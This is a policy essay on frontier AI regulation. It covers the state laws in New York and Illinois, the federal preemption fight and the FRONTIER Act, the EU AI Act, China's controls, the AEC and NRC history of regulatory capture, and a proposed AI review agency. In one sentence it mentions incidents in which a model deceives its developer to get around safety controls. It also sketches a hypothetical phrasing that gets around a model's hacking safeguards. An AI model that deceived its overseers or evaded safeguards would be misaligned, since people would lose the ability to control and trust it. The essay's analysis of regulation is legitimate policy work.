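New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 and signed negotiated amendments on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amendments removed the ban in the legislature's original version on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and brought the law close to California's. The main differences are a 72-hour deadline for most incident reports and penalties of up to $3 million for repeat violations, according to the National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*.

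Large developers must also register with a new office in the state's financial regulator and pay for the office's work. *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428* bars them from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without a current filing. The filing covers names, addresses, owners and contacts, but not evidence of safety, so the requirement is closer to a registration than a licence. The penalty for failing to file is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, which is negligible for a large developer.

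In July 2026, Illinois passed a similar law that also requires a yearly audit by an independent third party. It was the first state to require one, according to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*. The audits start in January 2028 (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI*). The developer hires the auditor, as it does under the White House Accord, but under the Illinois law the state can punish a company that has no audit.

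### The fight over preemption

Technology companies want preemption, in which federal law overrides state law. Matt Schruers, head of the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), argues that companies need one standard for all 50 states, and that conflicting rules cost small businesses most. This is a good argument about AI law in general, since states enacted 131 AI bills in 2025 by the association's count. It is weaker for frontier models, because the three state laws closely resemble one another and put their heaviest duties on large companies.

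Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator in Utah, replies that states acted because Congress did not. He said of a proposed freeze on state laws, "Three years is a lifetime in AI" (quoted in Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

Congress has so far refused to override state AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to strip a budget bill of a ten-year ban on them. Broadband Breakfast's *No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) traces Trump's later attempts by other means. In December 2025 he ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and made states with "onerous" laws ineligible for part of a federal broadband programme. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission sought comments on a policy statement that federal law already overrides conflicting state rules such as Colorado's.

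The privacy group EPIC says neither the president nor the commission has this power. EPIC has a strong case about the president, who cannot cancel a state law by executive order, though federal rules can override state law when Congress has authorised them. But the administration has had some success without a court ruling. Colorado replaced its 2024 AI law with a weaker one in May 2026, while xAI and the Justice Department were suing over the earlier law. In Utah, the White House told the state Senate's Republican leader that it was "categorically opposed" to Fiefia's frontier AI bill, which then failed in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

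In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed a compromise draft bill, the Great American AI Act. It would have put much of the state laws' content into federal law and stopped states from regulating the development of AI models for three years. States could still have regulated how people use AI. Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) reports that the draft would also have given CAISI a permanent legal basis and $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029.

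The draft went beyond the state laws by requiring federally licensed auditors to check large developers every six months. But the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* points out that the draft left out one type of incident the states cover, in which a model deceives its developer to get around safety controls. Many laws don't separate development from use. A rule about what a chatbot may say to children, for instance, might require changes to the chatbot's training. In a joint letter, 203 state legislators predicted that companies would use the clause to challenge many kinds of state law in court. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI liked the draft's focus on catastrophic risk but said it did too little to justify overriding the states, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three year preemption of state laws* (2026).

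Obernolte and Trahan turned the frontier part of the draft into the FRONTIER Act, which they introduced on 23 July. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan sets out the Act's three tiers.

| Tier | Who is in it | Main added duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone training a model with more than 10^26 operations | Report on each new model, and report safety incidents |
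| Large | Revenue above $50 million, and at least $1 billion spent on AI development in three years | Published safety plan that meets federal minimum standards, yearly audit |
| Very large | Revenue above $5 billion, and at least $10 billion spent in three years | Continuous assessment by a licensed outside body |

The outside auditor would judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This is far harder than checking whether a company followed its plan, and there is no agreed method for making that judgment. If the auditor found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce.

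The secretary could then suspend a model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, with renewal only on a new finding. Each order would have to state its reasons and the conditions for lifting it, and the developer could seek a quick hearing and then go to court. Breaking an order would cost up to $10 million per violation per day. These orders would be the only way federal officials could restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Under the bill, officials could still have acted against Fable 5 as fast as they did on 12 June, but they could not have sent a letter without details. The bill also treats any theft of weights as an incident, which closes the gap in SB 53.

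The July version would have barred states from imposing new disclosure, auditing and incident-reporting duties on developers. In November Trahan instead proposed "floor preemption", which would leave in place state laws stricter than the federal one. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) asks whether that would leave the industry with the same patchwork it has now. It probably would in part, but companies would at least know the minimum requirements that apply in every state.

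Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, and Trahan may go ahead with the bill without Obernolte, who had not agreed to her changes. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that her new version would also require disclosures and audits when a company uses AI to build its next models with little human involvement. She would have to reintroduce the bill in the new Congress, and Trump could veto it.

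### The European Union's AI Act

The EU's AI Act covers more developers than the American state laws. Since August 2025, a company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU has had to keep technical documentation, inform businesses that build on the model about its abilities and limits, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training content. The act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. Belfield puts GPT-4, from 2023, at 2 × 10^25, which is above the European threshold but well below the American one.

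Developers of systemic-risk models must also test them, including by attacking them to find weaknesses. They must reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. Publishing a model's weights does not exempt its developer from these duties, as Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) explains.

In 2025, independent experts wrote a code of practice on how to comply with the law. It gives developers between two and 15 days to report an incident, depending on the harm. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI have signed it, but Meta refused. The code combines partnership with constraint, because signing is voluntary but a company that doesn't sign must show in another way that it obeys the law.

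The European Commission gained the power to enforce these duties on 2 August 2026. According to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026), the Commission can inspect models, restrict their sale and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of $50 billion could be fined up to $1.5 billion, which is 1,500 times California's maximum for a single violation. Companies have until August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before August 2025 into compliance.

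The Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August 2026. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives the date as the 29th, but Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives the 24th. Some developers had to answer questions about security, outside evaluation and monitoring after release. The office sent another set of questions to more than 30 companies that had not published proper summaries of their training data. In November the Commission also questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026).

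Chinese companies were among those that received requests. In the race model described earlier, a rule that binds only the leader can cause it to lose to a rival. The EU's law applies to companies that sell their models in the EU, wherever they are headquartered, so it covers both the leader and its rival if they want European customers. It is harder to enforce against a Chinese developer that posts its model's weights online and has no European business to fine.

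The EU has also postponed part of the act. The Digital Omnibus, a law in force since 27 July 2026, delayed the rules for "high-risk" uses of AI such as hiring, credit and policing from August 2026 to December 2027. The rules for AI in products such as medical devices and toys will now apply from August 2028, a year later than planned. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) attributes the delay to late technical standards and slow progress in setting up national authorities. The duties for general-purpose models stayed on schedule.

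Europe has no developer to match the American leaders, a gap that critics of regulation often cite. The AI Act cannot have caused it, because the Act's rules for models began to apply years after American companies had taken the lead. Older European rules might have contributed, along with scarcer venture capital and a more divided market.

### China funds and binds its companies

China's government controls its technology companies more tightly than either Washington or Brussels does, and spends heavily to build them up.

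In November 2020 Chinese regulators halted the share sale of Ant Group, a payments company, two days before trading was due to start. The sale would have been the largest in history, at about $37 billion. Ant's founder, Jack Ma, had just criticised the regulators in a speech. In April 2021 regulators fined Alibaba, which Ma also founded, 18.2 billion yuan ($2.8 billion) for stopping merchants from selling on rival sites. That summer they began investigating the ride-hailing company Didi days after it listed in New York, banned for-profit tutoring in school subjects and limited children to three hours of online games a week. Chinese technology companies lost more than $1 trillion in market value.

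The economy was slowing by 2022, and Beijing changed course. The Communist Party's leaders promised in April to support the internet platforms, and in January 2023 a senior central bank official said the campaign was basically complete. Xi Jinping met Ma and other founders in public in February 2025. The legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang argues in *High Wire* (2024) that such swings are typical of Chinese regulation. In her account, officials tolerate abuses until top leaders signal them to act and then overreact, and few courts or interest groups are strong enough to slow them down.

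China's 2023 rules on generative AI are steadier. A company that offers the public a service that can influence opinion must pass a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration of China. Under a 2024 technical standard, it must write at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90% of a sample of the answers must be acceptable. The model must refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse, and no more than 5% of those it should answer. The administration had registered 302 services by the end of 2024.

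China requires approval before release, the strictest rule in force in any of the three places, but the tests mostly check for political and other forbidden content, and much less for whether a model could help someone build a weapon. The rules also exempt research and internal use, so a developer can start training its next model while officials assess the current one.

The Chinese state also invests heavily. The third round of its national chip fund raised 344 billion yuan (about $47 billion) in 2024, and a national AI fund of 60 billion yuan followed in January 2025. In *Government as Venture Capitalists in AI* (2024), Martin Beraja, Wenwei Peng and colleagues found that state funds had invested $184 billion in 9,623 Chinese AI companies between 2000 and 2023. Some of the money was wasted, and in 2022 investigators detained several managers of the chip fund for suspected corruption. In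 *Innovation Ecosystems Theory Revisited* (2020), Arenal, Armuña and colleagues credited China's progress partly to wide adoption of AI and to regions competing for talent and capital, and saw most of that progress in consumer products. DeepSeek grew out of a private hedge fund.

The state also wants civilian research to serve the armed forces. Xi has overseen this policy, called military-civil fusion, through a special commission since 2017. *Harnessed Lightning* (2021), by Ryan Fedasiuk, Jennifer Melot and Ben Murphy, examined 343 contracts for AI equipment that the Chinese military awarded in 2020 and found that most of the suppliers were private technology companies founded after 2010, not state arms makers. In *Myths and Realities of China's Military-Civil Fusion Strategy*, published the same year, Elsa Kania and Lorand Laskai warned that Chinese officials often complain about how badly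 the policy works. Still, a Chinese developer that publicly refused the army's terms could not expect the protection that Anthropic got from Judge Lin.

China has narrowed the American lead under these controls, so binding rules do not always make a country lose a race. But the evidence supports only a modest conclusion, because the 2020–22 campaign hit shopping, ride-hailing, tutoring and games while the government kept favouring AI. Beijing also softened its demands when they threatened growth, and nobody knows how fast Chinese companies would have moved without them. A country that is behind and learns from the leader's models may also lose less from slow approvals at home than the leader would. Still, China's experience suggests that a government can check products before release without giving up the race if it decides quickly and does not restrict research.

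China's example also shows that a government can constrain companies without being accountable for how it does so. Chinese developers answer to officials, but no independent court, legislature or newspaper can question those officials' decisions. Americans could read Judge Lin's findings about the Pentagon, but Ant's investors never got a comparable account of why regulators had stopped the company's share sale.

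### Measured effects on innovation

The best-studied digital rule is the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018 to any company handling the personal data of people in the EU. In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (2022), Rebecca Janssen, Reinhold Kesler and colleagues followed 4.1 million apps in Google's store from 2016 to 2019. About a third of the apps disappeared when the law took effect, and the number of new ones fell by half. Many of the lost apps had few users. The fall in new apps matters more, because nobody can tell in advance which will succeed, and the researchers estimate that it reduced the benefit consumers get from apps by about a third. The study's main weakness is that it has no unaffected group for comparison, since the law affected app makers worldwide.

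In *The Short-Run Effects of GDPR on Technology Venture Investment* (2018), Jian Jia, Ginger Zhe Jin and Liad Wagman compared investment in technology start-ups in the EU and the United States. After the GDPR took effect, the number of European deals fell by 17.6% relative to American ones, and the average deal shrank by 39.6%. These figures cover only the first few months, when some investors may have been waiting to see how officials would apply the law.

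The GDPR also helped the largest suppliers of website technology. Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg studied more than 27,000 websites for *Privacy and Market Concentration* (2023). Just after the law took effect, the sites used 15% fewer outside suppliers and the market became 17% more concentrated, though the number of suppliers they used had recovered by the end of 2018.

These studies give good reason for caution about broad rules that apply to every small business. They are less relevant to SB 53 or the FRONTIER Act, which put most of their duties on companies that spend billions. A hypothetical compliance cost of $20 million a year would be 4% of revenue for a developer that earns $500 million, but 0.04% for one that earns $50 billion. Developers are also unlikely to abandon a large market as the app makers did, although Meta and Apple delayed some AI features in Europe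 in 2024 and blamed EU rules.

Rules that apply only above a certain company size can discourage smaller companies from growing to that size. In France, many labour laws apply once a company has 50 employees. In *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation* (2021), Philippe Aghion, Antonin Bergeaud and John Van Reenen measured the effect using data on French companies and their patents. Companies just below 50 employees were less likely to innovate than smaller ones, and their innovation rose less when demand for their exports grew. Using a model of the economy based on these patterns, the economists estimated that the rules lower innovation by about 5.4%. The loss was in small improvements, while companies that innovated despite the rules tended to aim for larger advances.

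Frontier laws also have thresholds, but a developer that expects to double its sales will not hold them at $500 million to avoid writing a safety plan. It could more easily end a training run at 9 × 10^25 operations to stay under the American threshold of 10^26. That would matter if the last tenth of the run would have improved the model much, or if careless developers kept their training runs just below the threshold. The finding about larger advances is encouraging for a race that depends on them, though patents by French manufacturers are only indirect evidence about AI models.

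Environmental rules have a longer record. Michael Porter and Claas van der Linde argued in 1995 that well-designed rules could push companies into innovations that repay the cost of complying. *The Porter Hypothesis at 20* (2013), a review of the evidence, found good evidence that such rules increase innovation but mixed evidence that they raise profits. *The Impacts of Environmental Regulations on Competitiveness* (2017), another review, concluded that countries with stricter rules suffer small short-term losses in trade, jobs and productivity, mostly in heavily polluting industries. It also found that the rules lead to cleaner technology, but that the gains to companies don't cover the cost of complying.

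Calel and Dechezleprêtre (2016), one of the stronger studies in this field, compared companies in the EU's carbon market with similar companies outside it. It found that the market raised low-carbon patenting by as much as 10% in the companies it covered, without reducing their other patenting. Safety laws could likewise move AI research towards monitoring and security, which customers value anyway. But a steelmaker can recover a small loss of trade over the following years, whereas people who fear a decisive AI lead believe that falling a few months behind could be permanent.

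Data on the cost of AI laws themselves are poor. In 2021 the European Commission predicted that the AI Act would add €6,000 to €7,000 to the cost of a typical €170,000 high-risk system, plus €3,000 to €7,500 for outside verification. The total is 5% to 9% of the system's price, but these are forecasts for products such as hiring software. CCIA's chief economist estimates that overriding state AI laws of every kind would benefit the federal budget by $600 billion by 2035. About $561 billion of that is tax revenue from faster AI adoption, which the association assumes preemption would bring.

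None of these figures measures the burden that SB 53 or the EU's model rules have placed on a frontier developer. The burden of disclosure is probably small, because the California Legislature found that the major developers were already publishing safety plans voluntarily. Neither law requires official approval before release, so both should slow developers little unless a regulator orders a model off the market. Requiring approval before training or release could slow them much more. The closest measurements are the review times given earlier for medicines and Chinese chatbots, which ranged from weeks to most of a year.

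## Keeping promotion and regulation apart

A regulator that can delay a product needs some independence from the officials who want the product soon. When the United States opened nuclear power to private companies in 1954, it made one agency responsible for both promoting and regulating the industry. Congress abolished that agency in 1974.

### The Atomic Energy Commission

The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) began in the 1940s as the manager of a government monopoly. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 let companies build reactors and required the commission to encourage them while protecting the public from radiation. The commission also continued to make nuclear weapons.

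Walker (2000), in *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946-1999*, attributes the hurry to develop nuclear power mostly to fear of falling behind Britain and the Soviet Union, since forecasters saw no immediate need for nuclear electricity. In 1953 Commissioner Thomas Murray warned of a "nuclear power race". He thought countries short of energy would side with the Soviet Union if it won.

Companies were less eager, because for years nuclear electricity would cost more than electricity from coal or oil. In 1955 the commission offered to do research for them in its own laboratories, subsidise some of theirs and lend them fuel free for seven years. It then had a stake in the programme's success. Some members of Congress added to the pressure by wanting the government to build reactors itself if companies held back. Commissioner Willard Libby worried that nuclear power would be "killed aborning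 by unnecessary regulation".

In January 1956 a group of utilities led by Detroit Edison applied to build an advanced type of reactor within thirty miles of Detroit and Toledo. The commission's outside experts, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, reported that they had too little information to be sure the reactor could run safely there. While the staff were still reviewing the application, the commission's chairman, Lewis Strauss, told Congress he intended to attend the ground-breaking ceremony. The commission refused to give the experts' report to the governor of Michigan, and offered it to its congressional oversight committee only on condition of secrecy.

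The commissioners approved construction in August by three to one. Harold Vance, who voted in favour, admitted that they would not ordinarily do so with safety questions open, but said that waiting "might delay a very important program". The company had to answer those questions before it could run the reactor. A conditional permit like this saves time, but it works only if the regulator is willing to refuse the final licence after the company has paid for the plant. In 1966, a cooling fault melted two of the reactor's 103 fuel assemblies. *Regulating Change and Changing Regulation* (Longstreth, Saunders and colleagues, 2026) notes that no radiation escaped and that the accident did not seriously test the other layers of protection.

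Congress considered separate agencies as early as 1956, but its staff advised against them, mainly because a body that only regulated would struggle to recruit qualified people. Senator Clinton Anderson instead attached conditions to insurance that the industry wanted. Private insurers would cover only $60 million of damage per reactor, and companies threatened to stop building unless the government covered more. Anderson's 1957 bill offered another $500 million. It also gave the expert committee a permanent legal basis, made its reports on licence applications public and required a public hearing on every reactor. The commission disliked these conditions but accepted them to get the insurance.

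The commission's conflict of interest became more serious in the late 1960s, when utilities ordered reactors much larger than any then running. Its licensing and inspection work grew roughly sixfold between 1965 and 1970, while its regulatory staff grew by half. If one of the new reactors lost its cooling water, the fuel might melt through the containment building, so safety depended on emergency cooling systems that nobody had tested at full scale. The commission nevertheless moved money from research on those systems to developing a new kind of reactor.

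When researchers ran small tests in late 1970 and early 1971, about 90% of the emergency water flowed out through the break without reaching the core. Their model core was nine inches long, compared with 144 inches in a power reactor, so the tests did not prove that real systems would fail. The commission still tried to keep the results from the public and even from its overseers in Congress. It was under pressure to license plants faster and was asking President Nixon to support the new reactor. The results came out anyway, and the commission had to hold public hearings that lasted 135 days.

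By 1974, both supporters and critics of nuclear power wanted to separate its promotion from its regulation, according to *Our History* by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). Critics wanted stricter oversight, while President Nixon, facing an energy crisis, wanted an agency that could concentrate on licensing plants and presumably do it faster. President Ford signed the separation into law that October. The new NRC took over regulation. Promotion went to an energy research agency that became part of the Department of Energy in 1977 (Wellock and Boyle, 2025, *Atomic Fission*).

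The AEC's staff wrote careful safety rules and imposed some of them over the industry's protests, and Walker, who was the NRC's official historian, does not accuse the agency of ignoring safety. In his account, officials found it easier to assume that research would eventually answer the safety questions than to assume that companies would build reactors. This bias is hard to prevent with rules against corruption, because the officials believed they were serving the public.

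### The opposite complaint

In March 1979 about half the core of a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania melted, and a presidential commission found that some NRC offices still had the AEC's "promotional philosophy". The NRC then became much stricter. It stationed two inspectors at every plant, and it issued eight times as many fines in 1987 as in 1978. One reactor at Beaver Valley in Pennsylvania had taken six years to get from construction permit to operating licence, while a second at the same site took 13 years and opened in 1987.

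Nuclear construction was in trouble before the NRC replaced the AEC, though critics blame the NRC for its collapse. The average wait for a construction permit rose from about a year in the mid-1960s to more than 18 months by 1970. Longstreth and colleagues put the 1970 figure at 37 months. Utilities stopped ordering new reactors in 1978, before the Three Mile Island accident, as growth in demand for electricity slowed and labour and borrowing became more expensive.

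The evidence that the NRC regulated badly is stronger. In a 1994 study that several utilities commissioned, 41% of the plant employees surveyed reported retribution from the NRC for not agreeing to its requests. Three years later, Congress's auditors found that the agency had tolerated declining safety at some plants. Longstreth and colleagues write that the NRC seemed to Congress "both captured and capricious". Separation had made the agency more willing to say no, but its inspectors still did not know which faults mattered.

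In 1998 a senator threatened to cut the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's budget by a third. Two years later the commission adopted a system that ranks faults by their importance to safety, and both the industry and a prominent critic of nuclear safety praised it. By then American reactors were starting to exceed 90% of their maximum output, up from just over 60% in the 1980s. The operators probably deserve most of the credit, but strict inspection did not prevent the improvement.

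The ADVANCE Act of 2024 directed the NRC not to limit nuclear power unnecessarily and cut the hourly fee for reviewing advanced reactors to less than half the normal rate. Trump went further in May 2025 with the White House's *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, which sets an 18-month deadline for deciding on a new reactor and caps the fees the NRC can recover, so the agency loses money if a review takes too long. The American Nuclear Society's *Nuclear EOs* (2026) counted five final and seven proposed rules by May 2026, out of a planned 27. New rules also set deadlines for contested hearings from December 2026, according to the National Law Review's *Navigating Nuclear* (2026).

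NRC reviews have become faster. The agency finished its technical review of a TerraPower reactor in Wyoming in 18 months, nine months early and 11% under budget. But it is also losing staff. FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD* cites a White House proposal to cut nearly 200 more jobs and a commissioner's complaint that the most experienced staff have left. Longstreth and colleagues warn that an agency with short deadlines and too few staff may simply delay the official start of its reviews.

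Some of the new rules weaken the arrangements of 1957 and 1974. Applicants can now reuse safety data from demonstration reactors authorised by the Pentagon or by the Department of Energy, which inherited the AEC's job of promoting nuclear power. The NRC says this makes reviews more efficient and has promised to keep them independent, but critics fear that the public will not be able to see classified data. In November 2026 the agency also narrowed the work of the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, whose warning the AEC had withheld in 1956. The Vanguard USA's *NRC Narrows ACRS Reviews, Sets a Seven-Member Minimum* (2026) reports that the committee will concentrate on "novel or noteworthy" safety issues. Its chairman supports the change, which may give the committee's experts more time for difficult cases.

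### How an industry captures its regulator

Regulatory capture can happen without bribery, when a company influences its regulator through the information it supplies, the people it hires, the money it spends and the goals it shares with officials. A strategic race strengthens all four kinds of influence.

A regulator often learns about a product from the company that makes it. Brundage (2026) warns that outsiders cannot reliably judge whether leading AI developers' safety and security claims are accurate. In a race, officials have less time to check such claims, and companies can refuse to publish details on the grounds that a rival state would read them. Companies also help write the rules, through proposals such as OpenAI's *A Blueprint for a Federal Framework*. That proposal may contain good ideas, but officials need their own experts to tell which parts mainly suit OpenAI.

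People who move between an agency and the industry bring knowledge with them, but an official who hopes for a job at a company may avoid offending it. Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the government's AI Safety Institute, joined Anthropic within months of leaving in 2025. In June 2025 the Army commissioned senior executives from Meta, OpenAI and Palantir as part-time lieutenant colonels to advise it on technology. Neither case is evidence of wrongdoing. A government in a hurry cannot train enough specialists, so it brings them in from the companies it buys from or oversees.

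AI companies and their investors also spent heavily before the November 2026 elections. Leading the Future, a political group, raised about $125 million in 2025 to support candidates who favour light national rules. Its main donors include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. One of the group's first targets was Alex Bores, a congressional candidate who had sponsored New York's RAISE Act. Meta committed about $65 million to state elections. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which backs candidates who want AI safeguards. Meta also spent about $26 million on federal lobbying in 2025, while OpenAI and Anthropic spent about $3 million each.

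Some of this money supported opposing sides, and the spending did not always succeed. The Senate, for example, rejected a ban on state AI laws that much of the industry wanted. But a race gives companies more to gain from political influence, because a company that politicians consider vital to national strength can expect contracts and protection as well as lighter rules. If the government also owns shares in the company, it has its own financial reason to regulate lightly.

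Shared goals are the hardest channel of influence to block, and the AI testing body CAISI has a conflict much like the AEC's. It belongs to the Commerce Department, which promotes American business. When the department gave CAISI its current name in 2025, it also told the institute to guard American technology against burdensome foreign regulation. CAISI cannot license or block models, so its dual role does less harm than the AEC's did. That would change if Congress gave it those powers and left it in the Commerce Department. ControlAI, a campaign group, has proposed making the institute an independent regulator outside the department.

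### Conditions on CHIPS Act money

A government can attach rules to its help, as Anderson did with nuclear insurance. RAND reviewed security rules in the nuclear, chemical and health care industries and found that regulators combined rewards with penalties to change companies' incentives to protect themselves. The CHIPS Act did the same with its $39 billion in subsidies for American chip factories.

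| Condition | How the government enforces it |
|---|---|
| Build the factory on schedule | It pays in stages as the company reaches agreed milestones |
| Do not greatly expand advanced chipmaking in China for ten years | It can take back the whole grant (a clawback) |
| Do not share sensitive technology with certain Chinese and other foreign organisations | It can take back the whole grant |
| Do not spend the grant on dividends or buying back shares | It can audit the spending |
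| Share unexpectedly high profits, for grants above $150 million | It can collect up to 75% of the grant |

A company that received a $1 billion grant and did far better than it had forecast could owe up to $750 million in shared profits. Paying in stages is easier to enforce than a clawback, because the government still holds the money. With a clawback, officials have to demand money back from a company they want to succeed, perhaps when it is already in trouble.

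Intel's case shows how easily officials can give such conditions away. By early 2025 the company had received $2.2 billion of a grant worth up to $7.9 billion, and had postponed the opening of its first Ohio factory from 2025 to about 2030. When the government took its stake in Intel that August, it gave up its clawback and profit-sharing rights. The Commerce Department also dropped the construction milestones and paid the rest of the grant early. The public got valuable shares in return but lost its main way to make Intel build the factories on time.

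The limits on share buybacks and foreign expansion, which Congress wrote into the law, survived. The department had added the profit-sharing requirement itself. If Congress wants a condition to outlast a change of administration, it should put the condition in the statute and not let officials waive it.

### Chips in return for oversight

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Haydn Belfield suggests rewarding AI developers that accept oversight with access to advanced chips, which they want more than cash. Only these companies could gather enough chips for a frontier training run. Officials would register the chips, track each one from owner to owner and carry out random audits. Eventually, the same rule could apply to countries, so that a state without approved regulation of its own could not import the best chips.

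The threat of losing access to chips takes effect before a company has built anything dangerous, and even a rich company can't buy its way out of it. But the US government does not own the chips that Nvidia sells, and export law does not cover ordinary sales between American companies, so Congress would have to pass a new law to control those sales. A developer that already had 100,000 chips could also keep training for years. Belfield accepts that the plan would be less useful if better algorithms reduced the need for chips or if developers learned to spread training over many small sites.

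The plan would also give officials a new way to favour particular companies. An agency that wanted a national champion could approve one company's chips quickly and make that company's competitors wait. Published criteria, deadlines and a right of appeal would make that harder.

### Published results, inspectors and expiry dates

Requiring an agency to publish its test results makes it harder for the agency to hide bad news. The 1957 law stopped the AEC from withholding its expert committee's reports on licence applications, but it did not cover the AEC's own research, so the agency could still try to keep the results of the cooling tests from the public. A similar law for AI would need to cover all serious findings, except details that would help an attacker. Under such a law, administration officials could not have paused CAISI's public reports simply by telling it to stop publishing them.

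An inspector general is an official who audits an agency from within and reports to both its head and Congress. Inspectors general can expose excessive regulation as well as leniency. In 1997 the NRC's inspector general criticised the agency for responding to a scandal at one plant by enforcing every rule strictly, which drew attention to minor faults. Inspectors general are weaker than Truman's wartime Senate committee in one respect, because a president can remove them. Trump dismissed about 17 in January 2025 without giving Congress the notice that the law requires. A federal judge later ruled the dismissals unlawful but did not reinstate the inspectors.

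An expiry date makes officials justify an emergency power again only if renewal takes some effort. After the main export control law lapsed in 2001, presidents kept the controls going until 2018 by declaring a national emergency and renewing it every year. The FRONTIER Act's requirement of a new finding for each renewal would be harder to get around.

### Rasser's agency

Martijn Rasser wants to combine many of these tools in a new AI security review agency. He works for the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank founded by Eric Schmidt, and used to be an executive at two AI start-ups. Under Rasser's plan, every frontier model would go through a 30-day review before release, with outside evaluators checking the results. If someone later reported a serious danger, the agency would have 72 hours to assess the claim. It could then issue a temporary order, with the remedy depending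 on the danger, but would have to give its reasons in writing within 30 days. Orders would lapse if the agency missed its deadlines, and developers could challenge them in court.

| What the agency finds | What it can require |
|---|---|
| A narrow way around the safeguards | A repair and monitoring |
| Moderate help to people who misuse the model | Limited access and more detailed records of use |
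| A highly dangerous ability behind weak safeguards | Temporary restrictions until the developer fixes the problem |
| An acute threat to national security | An emergency order and a classified review |

**Would companies capture it?** Rasser replies that the present system is already open to capture. He cites the June shutdown, which began when Amazon, both an investor in Anthropic and a competitor, took its concerns privately to a cabinet secretary. His agency would publish unclassified findings, restrict staff from moving straight into industry jobs and get its money from Congress instead of company fees. These protections are sensible, but he goes too far in saying that the risk of capture would be "strictly less" than it is now. A permanent agency would give companies one set of officials to court for years, which they don't have when decisions are improvised.

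His plan for several competing evaluators could also backfire. If developers chose and paid their own evaluators, one known for leniency would attract the most business. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), a rival plan from Americans for Responsible Innovation, also gives the government emergency powers subject to prompt court review. But it would have government examiners check developers first, and bring in outside evaluators only once their market could resist capture. Rasser could reduce the incentive for leniency by having the agency assign an evaluator to each model and pay for the work.

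**Would presidents politicise the agency?** To prevent this, Rasser relies partly on fixed, staggered terms for the agency's leaders, but the Supreme Court had weakened that protection three weeks before he published his plan. On 29 June 2026 it ruled 6–3 that Trump could dismiss a member of the Federal Trade Commission without cause, as Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026) reports. DLA Piper's *Supreme Court overrules Humphrey's Executor, upholds Federal Reserve independence* (2026) explains that the ruling lets presidents remove the heads of most independent agencies at will. That would almost certainly include the heads of an agency that can order a model off the market.

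The rest of Rasser's plan would still restrain a president. A new director could change a decision but would have to publish a finding that outside experts could criticise and a judge could reject. This requirement would have made it harder to punish Anthropic for its opinions, though a president could still appoint a director willing to publish weak reasons. Trump has already dismissed a member of the NRC, an agency with a much longer record of independence.

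Rasser expects the 30-day review to add less than a month because it would run mostly alongside the tests developers already do. The number of reviews also looks manageable. If five developers each released six models a year, the agency would have two or three reviews under way at any time. Finding people who can do them would be harder. Rasser says CAISI, which would form the core of the new agency, has about 30 staff and has received only about $30 million since 2024. He cites an estimate that it needs $84 million a year.

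A deadline protects developers from an agency that never decides, but it also lets an administration weaken reviews by cutting staff. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) makes this criticism of a different plan, in which a developer could release its model if CAISI had not finished testing it in time. Rasser's proposal has a similar weakness, because the orders he proposes lapse when the agency is late. Congress could allow one short extension if the agency explained publicly why it needed more time.

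### One security flaw under both systems

Suppose a developer plans to release a model on 1 March, and a certain way of phrasing requests gets around its safeguards against hacking. The table shows what happens to the flaw under each system.

| Stage | Present system | Rasser's agency |
|---|---|---|
| Late January | The developer can offer the model for testing | The developer must submit the model |
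| Testers find the flaw in February | The developer decides what to fix, and the public may never hear about it | The agency chooses a remedy and publishes a finding |
| Testers miss it, and a competitor reports it on 4 March | Officials can order a shutdown that day, negotiate privately or do nothing | The agency checks the claim against its earlier tests |
| 7 March | The model may be available or not, depending on what officials decided | The agency can issue a temporary order that fits the danger |
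| Early April | Any order stays in force until officials lift it | The agency must have given written reasons, or its order has lapsed |

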